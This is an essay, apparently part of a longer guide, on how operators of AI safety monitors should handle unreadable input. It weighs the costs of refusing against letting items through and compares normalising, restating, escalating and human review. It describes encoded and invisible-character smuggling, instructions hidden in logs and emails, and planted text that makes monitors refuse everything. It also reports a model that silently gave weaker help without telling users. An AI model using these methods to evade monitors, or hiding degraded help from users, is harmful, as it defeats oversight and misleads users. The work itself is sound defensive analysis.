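If letting a harmful item through is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the operator should refuse an item only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If letting it through is 999 times as bad, the operator should refuse once the chance that the item is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,000, so refusing can be right even when nearly everyone it affects is innocent.

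The monitor's own score can't replace *p*, because a classifier also scores text it can't interpret. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous items, which fall between the categories a classifier has learned, from novel items, which are unlike anything in its training data. Most classifiers give some indication that an item is ambiguous, because they learn the boundary between categories. They don't usually learn what the training data as a whole looks like, so they can't detect that a message in an unfamiliar code is novel.

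The operator therefore has to estimate *p* from past cases, for example by having people examine a random sample of items that the monitor couldn't read. This takes many cases when harm is rare. Even if reviewers found nothing harmful in 3,000 items, the operator could be only about 95% confident that the true share was below one in 1,000. The reviewers would also be unable to interpret some items. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes a similar problem with Chow's rule, which assumes the probabilities are known. It cites later work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

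### An illustrative example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot receives 5,000 unreadable requests in a month, and five of them are harmful. Refusing a harmless request counts as a loss of 1, which might stand for a few minutes of somebody's time. Letting a harmful one through counts as a loss of 1,000.

If the operator lets everything through, the five harmful requests cause a loss of 5,000. If it refuses everything, refusing the 4,995 harmless requests causes a loss of 4,995. Refusing everything is better by only 5, and it would be worse if one of the five harmful requests had been harmless.

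This example assumes that people send the same requests whatever the operator does. Attackers won't, because they choose methods that work. If they learn that unreadable requests get through, they might send 50 in a month instead of five. Letting everything through would then cost 50,000, while refusing would cost 4,950.

Refused attackers can try something else, which reduces the benefit of refusing. If 90% of them would succeed anyway by disguising their requests as ordinary prose, 45 of the 50 still cause harm. Refusing then prevents only 5,000 units of harm and causes 4,950 through wrongful refusals, a net benefit of only 50. If each wrongful refusal causes 20 units of harm instead of 1, refusing causes 99,000 units to prevent the same 5,000.

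| Of 5,000 unreadable requests | Total cost of letting them through | Total cost of refusing them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 are harmful, *C* = 1 | 5,000 | 4,995 |
| 50 are harmful, *C* = 1 | 50,000 | 4,950 |
| 50 are harmful, 90% of attackers succeed anyway, *C* = 1 | 50,000 | 49,950 |
| 50 are harmful, 90% of attackers succeed anyway, *C* = 20 | 50,000 | 144,000 |

In the last two rows, the cost of refusing includes 45,000 for the attackers who succeed by other means. With *C* = 20, refusing would be a mistake even if every attacker gave up, because it would cost 99,000 and prevent only 50,000 of harm.

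The formula can take account of attackers who switch. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that would succeed in some other form. Refusing then prevents only (1 − *s*)*H* of harm for each harmful item, and is cheaper when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + (1 − *s*)*H*)

When *s* is 90% and *C* is 1, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, just below the third row's 1% rate of harmful requests. When *C* is 20, it rises to about 17%.

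### How attackers and innocent users adapt

There is good evidence that attackers adapt, but no published figure for *s* for unreadable input. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences with strong results on fixed tests have failed once attackers could study them and adjust. It also describes different methods of attack. One automated method uses access to a model's internals to produce text that nobody can read. Another needs no such access and produces ordinary conversation, by having a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and try again.

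Attackers who can no longer send gibberish can therefore use a readable method that requires less access. Their success rate with it depends on the rest of the system. If the classifier handles plain text well, *s* may be low, and refusing unreadable input blocks one of the few attacks that still work. If the classifier often misses harmful requests in plain text, most attackers can simply switch to the readable method. A strict rule on unreadable input may therefore help operators with weak classifiers the least, even though they might expect it to help them the most.

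Attackers' adaptation can also mislead an operator who checks whether the rule works. Suppose the operator in the example starts refusing unreadable requests and the number of harmful ones falls from 50 to two. From the new figures, the operator would calculate that letting everything through costs 2,000 and refusing costs 4,950, and might drop the rule. The attackers would then return. The operator needs the value of *p* that would apply if it let the material through, which it can't observe while it is refusing.

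Innocent people adapt too, and this can reduce *C*. If the system explains why it refused a developer's log, the developer might delete the image data and paste only the error message. After a few refusals, the developer may do this automatically. But a biologist can't shorten a protein sequence this way, because the deleted letters may be the ones that matter. People who write in a language the monitor can't read often have no other way to send their message.

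### Estimating the harm

The result depends heavily on *H*, which is the hardest number to estimate. In the first version of the example, with five harmful requests, letting everything through costs 500 if *H* is 100 and 50,000 if *H* is 10,000, while refusing costs 4,995 either way. A tenfold error in estimating *H*, in either direction, can therefore make one policy look clearly better than the other.

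Such errors are easy to make when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate an average. If an operator assumes that one successful attack would be a billion times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should refuse unreadable input even if only two in a billion such inputs are harmful, which in practice means always refusing it. The same reasoning would justify refusing almost any readable question about biology, as Anthropic did at first with Fable 5.

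An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by working backwards from the refusals to the harm that would justify them. Refusing 4,995 harmless requests to stop five harmful ones makes sense only if letting a harmful request through is at least 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Judging whether that ratio is reasonable may be easier than putting a number on *H*. A ratio of 999 seems low for a chatbot that can explain dangerous chemistry and far too high for one that recommends films.

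*H* should also include only the harm that letting the request through would add. The guarded model won't give a useful answer to a request it can't read, and it may refuse the request even if it can read it. Suppose a successful attack would do 100,000 in harm, but the model can read only half of the harmful requests that the monitor can't, and refuses 90% of those. Letting one through then adds 5,000 in harm on average.

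The added harm is also smaller when people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a method that Amazon researchers used in June 2026 to make the model find weaknesses in software. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. By this measure, blocking the method prevented little harm. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and says that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

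This decision makes more sense given what had happened to Anthropic. After the US government learned of the method, it imposed export controls, and the company suspended Fable 5 for every user for more than two weeks. Letting such requests through could therefore do Anthropic serious harm even if it did the public little. An operator's private estimate of *H* may include lost sales, bad publicity and trouble with regulators, which can lead it to refuse more than the danger to the public would justify.

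### Who pays

The formula adds up losses that fall on different people. A wrongful refusal hurts the person who sent the harmless log, while answering a harmful request often hurts people who never used the chatbot. The operator bears only part of either loss. It will notice customers who leave because of refusals, but it may never hear about someone whose bank account was emptied with the chatbot's help, which could bias it toward answering. Another operator might be biased toward refusing, because a single harmful answer can reach the newspapers while thousands of wrongful refusals do not.

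An average value for *C* also hides how unevenly refusals affect people. A value of 1 could mean that everyone loses a few minutes, or that most people lose nothing while a few lose something important. In a support forum post, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, Pierre-Yves (2025) reported that Microsoft's filter had blocked an instruction telling his French chatbot to ask whether users preferred formal or informal address, because it classified the sentence as sexual. Another developer replied that the filter was flagging half of a set of wartime reports from Sri Lanka that he wanted to summarise. These two complaints concern readable text and don't show how often such errors happen, but the first developer described his chatbot as unusable in ordinary conversation, which is a much greater loss than a few minutes.

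Combining all senders into one group can also make a poor policy look like the best available. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 unreadable requests come from established developer accounts and include one harmful request, while the other 1,000 come from new accounts and include four. Using the original costs, letting the developers' requests through costs 1,000 and refusing them costs 3,999. For the new accounts, letting the requests through costs 4,000 and refusing them costs 996. Letting the developers' requests through and refusing those from new accounts therefore costs 1,996 in total, less than half the cost of applying either rule to everyone.

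The benefit would shrink if attackers bought or stole developer accounts, and the policy would be unfair to newcomers with harmless logs. An operator should also choose carefully which groups to compare, because sorting people by account age is easier to defend than sorting them by language, even if the figures for both look equally informative.

### Making a system refuse on purpose

If a monitor refuses unreadable input, any attacker who can send it unreadable text can make the system stop. This is the denial of use that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

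Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a closely related attack on several monitors and models. They tried to make the monitor block harmless requests, rather than let harmful ones through. They planted text in the template that a user's software added to each request. About 30 characters were enough to make one monitor, Llama Guard 3, block more than 97% of users' requests. The planted text looked harmless, so a person checking the template might not have noticed anything wrong.

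The attack only works if the attacker can get text into somebody else's requests, for example by exploiting a flaw in their software or persuading them to install a template. The 97% result also relied on access to the monitor's internals, which are public for Llama Guard but not for most commercial monitors. And the researchers used text that the monitor wrongly flagged as unsafe, not text that it couldn't read. But if a monitor refuses whatever it can't read, an attacker might be able to use ordinary gibberish instead of a carefully designed phrase.

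Agents make planting text easier because they read material written by strangers. An agent that investigates faults on a shop's website reads its error logs, which may include whatever visitors typed into the search box. If a monitor refuses text it cannot interpret, a visitor who typed gibberish could prevent the agent from working on the fault. The visitor might be an attacker who wants the fault to remain, or someone who typed the gibberish by accident.

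The formula doesn't handle this case well because it assumes that a harmful item does damage only if the operator lets it through, whereas the gibberish in the log does damage only if the monitor refuses it. Refusals may also block many people's work at once. If 200 employees share an assistant that reads the same company handbook, one unreadable paragraph in the handbook could make the monitor refuse all 200 of them whenever they ask a question. A low value for *C*, estimated from single requests, would badly understate this harm.

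Letting unreadable text through isn't safe, because a visitor might type an encoded instruction that the agent can read but the monitor can't. It is usually better for an agent that makes payments to stop than to follow a stranger's instructions. But if an agent passes on urgent messages from patients, stopping could be more dangerous, and an attacker might want it to stop.

As with faulty internet routes, the operator can limit the damage by refusing only the unreadable part. If an assistant sorts a shop's email and one message contains an unreadable attachment, the monitor can withhold that attachment and let the assistant handle the rest. The sender then blocks only their own message. This works when the monitor checks each message separately. If it checks the whole inbox at once and reports only that something was unreadable, the shop's staff must find the message before the assistant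 can continue.

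## What can a monitor do besides refusing or letting through?

An operator can often repair an unreadable input or find a better way to read it. If neither works, the operator can let the guarded model answer under tighter limits, or delay the decision. Most documented examples concern requests that a classifier could interpret and flagged as dangerous, but the same methods could handle requests it can't interpret.

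### Normalising the text and passing on the checked version

Normalising an input helps when the same text can be written or read in several ways. It removes the difference between two readings only if the guarded model receives the normalised text.

Suppose a firm's agent may pay bills of up to 100 euros without approval, and a German supplier's bill asks for "1.500 euros", which means 1,500 in German notation. The monitor's software takes the dot for a decimal point and rewrites the amount as "1 euro 50 cents", which the monitor approves. If only the monitor gets the rewritten version, the agent reads the original correctly and pays 1,500 euros, an amount the monitor never judged. If the agent also gets the rewritten version, it pays 1.50 euros. That is the wrong amount, but the monitor approved it, and the supplier will soon complain about the underpayment.

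Decoding a message only for the monitor has the same weakness. The decoder may interpret the message differently than the guarded model does, or drop a passage that the guarded model reads.

The order of the steps matters too. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* describes programs that check data before converting it to standard form, and so miss data that becomes invalid after conversion. GCVE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry on the same weakness, adds that an application should not decode the same input twice. That rule is hard to keep when guarding a language model, because the model may itself decode any layer of encoding the software leaves behind. Text that still looks encoded after normalising therefore needs a different response.

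Unlike most of the other options, normalising doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, because software can apply it to every input. That matters for cases like the German bill, where nothing would have triggered an alarm. Rewriting only suspicious items gives up this advantage. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested rewriting as a defence against messages hidden in models' answers. Rewriting every answer stopped 103 of 104 messages from arriving whole, but rewriting only the answers flagged by a cautious detector stopped just one.

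The changes that normalisation makes to a text can also serve as a warning. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original with the normalised text, recording what the software removed, and requiring approval when risky characters appear near program code or database queries.

The main drawback of normalizing text is lost information. The Unicode standard defines four normal forms. The two stronger ones turn a raised 5 into an ordinary 5, so a question about 10⁵ volts becomes one about 105 volts. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text, since they can remove distinctions that affect the meaning. The other two preserve the raised 5 but leave more variants for the monitor to handle.

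Some tasks depend on the exact bytes of the input. A programmer might ask why a computer treats two identical-looking file names as different. If one name contains a look-alike letter from another alphabet, normalising could replace that letter, and the guarded model would then answer that the names match. A digital signature covers a file's exact contents, so even a harmless rewrite of the file invalidates the signature. An operator can keep the original for such work, but if the agent's tools open it, the agent is again reading something the monitor hasn't checked.

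More thorough normalising can cause more false alarms. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) cleaned disguised documents before giving them to nine detectors of AI-written text. A table of 47 look-alike characters, chosen to match the expected disguises, altered 3% of undisguised documents. Unicode's full list altered 15% and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. Neither list helped when someone had replaced words with synonyms, because software can't recover the original words. These detectors were not safety monitors, but anyone building a normaliser for a safety monitor has the same choice between a short list and a long one.

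### Stripping invisible characters

One simple kind of normalisation is removing Unicode characters that a language model can read but that do not appear on screen. A person might ask an assistant to summarise an email without knowing that it contains this hidden text.

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives code that strips one block of Unicode characters that can be used for smuggling before the text reaches the model. A single pass can leave some behind, so the Java version repeats until the text stops changing. AWS also lets customers block the whole message, but warns them to check first for false positives on their normal traffic.

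The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use the same hidden characters, so stripping them may leave the model with plain black flags, which most businesses can accept. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) points out that Indic scripts and many emoji need some invisible characters, so removing all of them would do more damage. Monitors already perform poorly in several Indic languages, and a careless filter would add to the problem by garbling the text. The paper recommends removing only the specific patterns used to hide text.

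Stripping can also protect innocent writers. When Shill and Nandi put invisible characters into human-written documents, one detector wrongly flagged about 98% of them as AI-written. Stripping out the characters returned the rate to 1%, and 97% of the cleaned documents matched their originals exactly.

Vendors have disagreed about whether this is their job. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that in October 2025 the security company FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted hidden text, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Google declined to act on FireTail's report, arguing that the technique could lead only to social engineering (tricking people) and so was not a security bug.

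That argument is reasonable for a chatbot whose users paste in their own text. It is weaker for an assistant that reads messages from strangers, because users can't guard against text that doesn't appear on the screen. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* notes that Gemini is closely integrated with Google's email and calendar.

GitHub filters out hidden text before it reaches Copilot cloud agent, its coding agent. The filter also removes HTML comments, which browsers don't display. It may occasionally remove a note that a programmer wanted the agent to read, but the programmer can rewrite it as visible text.

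A filter of this kind protects best against the attacks its designers had in mind. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that a fixed sanitiser cut attackers' success rate from 22.9% to 6.5% on one group of attacks, but only from 36.8% to 27.0% on a group withheld during its design.

### Asking the sender to restate

A chatbot can ask a person for a clearer version of their message, just as Claude Code has its agent write out the folder it wants to delete. This suits garbled, encoded or overlong messages, and some that lack context. It takes an innocent sender a little time and needs no extra staff.

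When a monitor asks the user for a clearer input, it should name the problem. For example, "I couldn't read the long block in the middle. Could you paste only the error message?" tells a developer what to do. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* shows an error for blocked prompts that only asks the user to modify the prompt and retry, and links to the documentation. OpenAI gives more guidance to users of its GPT-5.6 models, suggesting that they narrow the request and include only the context needed to explain the result they want.

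The new version must also replace the old one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that a flagged message left in the conversation can set off the safeguards again, and that editing it often helps. Leaving an unreadable message in place would be more dangerous, because the monitor might approve the clear version while the guarded model reads both.

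A description of an input is different from a restatement of it. If a user says that a locked file contains holiday photos, the monitor can check that sentence, but the file itself remains unchecked.

Asking the user to restate an input doesn't work when they can't, as with the Faroese speaker who knows no other language, or when they didn't write it. Anthropic's checks cover search results, files and connected services as well as the user's own words, so a user may not know which text caused a block.

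It also gives attackers another try, and they can learn from each reply whether the new version worked. Operators can limit the number of attempts or charge for them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It does this only in three categories where it measures few false positives. A charge for unreadable messages would be harder to justify, because it would also fall on users who paste in error logs.

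### Escalating to a stronger monitor

A larger monitor may be able to read text that a small one can't, so an operator can pass such text up a cascade like those described earlier.

Some requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models need an additional automated check, which makes the response take longer. Codex displays a notice explaining the delay. If the check finds the response safe, the response continues; otherwise the user learns that the content can't be shown. A user who doesn't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use this check.

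The delay can affect more than the suspicious request. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily check everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. If operators treated unreadable messages this way, a scientist who pasted in several protein sequences might wait longer for help with a holiday itinerary.

A stronger monitor helps little when the text doesn't contain the missing information, such as who owns job abc123. It also never receives messages that the small monitor has confidently misread. And it may be unable to interpret the text either, so the operator still needs a rule for that case.

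### Answering with a weaker model or fewer tools

An operator can also reduce the harm of a wrong decision by sending the input to a less capable model, which doesn't require anyone to read it. That model may fail to decode a disguised request, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and if it succeeds, its answer should be less useful to an attacker. An innocent sender still gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one.

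Anthropic varies its response to flagged inputs by subject. When the classifiers on its Fable models flag a biology question, Claude Opus 5 answers it, while the older Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions about offensive hacking. If the classifiers flag an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning, no other model answers. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and the conversation stays with the Opus model until they switch back.

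One of these safeguards was originally silent. Willison describes how, when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models and would not tell users when it did so. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

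The critics had good reason to object, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or publish a misleading comparison of models. If the switch is visible, an attacker learns that the request was flagged, but innocent people can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. OpenAI made the switch visible for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company routed high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, recorded which model had answered, and let users report mistakes.

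Switching to a weaker model gives little protection when the harm takes little skill, because an older model can still email a customer list to a stranger. The operator should take away the email tool instead, so that an assistant can summarise a message with an unreadable passage but can't send anything until it has finished with that message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* offers some support for this. It tested five models from two companies and found that they followed hidden instructions at most 17% of the time without tools, and that tools made the text much easier for them to decode. GitHub restricts its agent permanently, by limiting its internet access and letting it change only one branch of a project.

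Taking away an assistant's tools can leave work unfinished. For example, if a customer's garbled email contains a genuine refund request, an assistant without its payment tool can only explain why the refund has to wait.

### Holding the item for a person

A human reviewer can do things that a monitor can't, such as phoning the sender or asking a colleague who speaks Faroese. This makes human review the most flexible way to get missing context, but it is slow, and a stranger has to read what may be a private message.

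A monitor can hold a single item or restrict a whole account during a review. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may temporarily limit access to a model during a review if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and that this will sometimes affect legitimate security work. GitHub holds its agent's proposed code changes until a person reviews and merges them. Where a project requires approvals, the developer who requested the changes can't supply one.

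Reviewers need to see what the guarded model sees. Someone reading an email on an ordinary screen will approve it without noticing its invisible characters. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends displaying such characters as visible codes in generated program code, and a review screen could do the same for all text. Reviewers also need enough time and attention, which the paid testers evidently lacked when they approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands.

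### Letting it through, with a check or a record afterwards

Some vendors let unreadable input through because they expect to catch any harm in the model's answers. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this approach for encoded prompts. AWS reasons that people can encode text in layers, so decoding everything would take a lot of computation and would wrongly flag product codes and technical documents.

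This works as long as the answer is readable. AWS therefore has a separate filter for requests that ask the model to encode its reply, and customers with stricter needs can ban all encoded content. For an agent, the monitor must also check the proposed actions, because an agent can delete a folder and then write a harmless answer.

An operator can also let the item through and record it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that reports what the filter found but takes no action. AWS offers it mainly for testing a filter before it starts blocking content.

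Records can help an operator weigh refusing unreadable input against letting it through. An operator who lets it through and examines a random sample can estimate how much harmful material arrives when none is refused. The operator may also find a pattern in the log across many messages that look harmless one at a time.

An audit happens after the damage, so it suits systems where the operator can correct a mistake or suspend an account, such as a film recommender or an internal search tool. It can't recover leaked data. Logs of unreadable messages will also contain passwords and medical details that people pasted in by accident, so the operator has to restrict access to the logs and delete them on schedule. Someone also has to read the logs, because otherwise they offer no more protection than letting every message through.

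### When review is worth the price

The cost comparison in the previous section had two policies, and human review adds a third. Let *R* be the cost of reviewing one item. As before, *p* is the chance of harm, *H* the cost of a miss and *C* the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the reviewer is always right, review costs *R* and nothing else, so it is the cheapest policy when

*R* < *pH* and *R* < (1 − *p*)*C*

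Suppose that *p* is 1%, *H* is 1,000, *C* is 5 and *R* is 2. The average costs per item are:

1. Letting it through costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.
2. Refusing it costs 0.99 × 5 = 4.95.
3. Reviewing it costs 2.

With the same *H*, *C* and *R*, review has the lowest average loss for any *p* between 0.2% and 60%. But if the loss from a wrongful refusal were only 1, refusing would be better than review, with an average loss of 0.99 per item instead of 2.

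Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a share *m* of the harmful items and wrongly refuse a share *f* of the harmless ones, the cost becomes

*R* + *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

Waiting also has a downside. The table uses the numbers above, and one row includes an assumed loss of 1 for each hour an innocent sender is delayed.

| Policy | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| Let through | 10.00 |
| Refuse | 4.95 |
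| Review, with no errors or delay | 2.00 |
| Review, missing 20% of harmful items and refusing 5% of harmless ones | 4.25 |
| Review, missing 30% and refusing 5% | 5.25 |
| Review without errors, after a three-hour wait | 4.97 |

A reviewer who misses 30% of the harmful items is therefore worse than a blanket refusal, and so is one who makes no mistakes but takes three hours. A reviewer who approved dangerous items about 86% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, would raise the cost above 10.6, and the operator would do better to let everything through unread.

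Queues can make the delay much longer than three hours. If 200 items arrive each day and the staff can review 180, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a month it reaches 600, and a new item waits more than three days. Attackers can lengthen the queue by sending gibberish, which takes them seconds to produce and a reviewer several minutes to examine. Hurrying the staff shortens the queue but raises *m*.

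An operator therefore needs to choose one of the other options for when the queue is full. Anthropic's fallback service for developers fails closed in a similar shortage. If the substitute model is too busy to answer, the original refusal stands.

A weaker model can answer at once, and the average loss might be no higher than with a perfect reviewer. If the weaker model removed 90% of the harm, and its poorer answers meant a loss of 1 for each innocent sender, the average loss would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. An operator would have to test the 90% assumption, because the average loss would be 5.99 if the model removed only half of the harm.

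### Matching the options to the setting

A public chatbot has too many users for routine human review, but most of them are present and can restate a message. Restating is less useful in high-risk science because a protein sequence has no plainer form, and logging the input is not enough because the possible harm is too great. Knowing who sent the input can help. Anthropic gives verified life scientists access to models with more permissive safeguards, and OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work. Verification lowers *p* for that group, so a reviewer can spend time on researchers whose work a refusal would stop.

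Coding agents can restate a command within seconds, but their work often depends on exact characters, so cleaning incoming comments and web pages is safer than cleaning the code itself. A narrow business tool can avoid much of the problem by using a form that accepts only a date, a quantity and an order number. Staff can also read the messages that its monitor cannot interpret, because there are few of them.

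| Setting | First response | If the input is still unreadable | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Normalise all text, strip known hidden characters and ask the sender to restate | Escalate to a stronger monitor, then answer visibly with a weaker model | People who cannot restate, such as speakers of unsupported languages |
| High-risk science | Escalate to a monitor that can read the notation | Use a weaker model if tests show that it removes enough of the harm; offer verified researchers human review | Weaker models that still know too much, and reviewers without the expertise to judge |
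| Coding agents | Clean text from outside, and have the agent restate unclear commands | Withhold the tool or hold the action; log and audit reversible steps | Normalising code or files whose exact bytes matter |
| Narrow business tools | Accept fixed formats and ask the customer to correct the entry | Pass the message to staff | Queues that nobody clears, especially for urgent messages |
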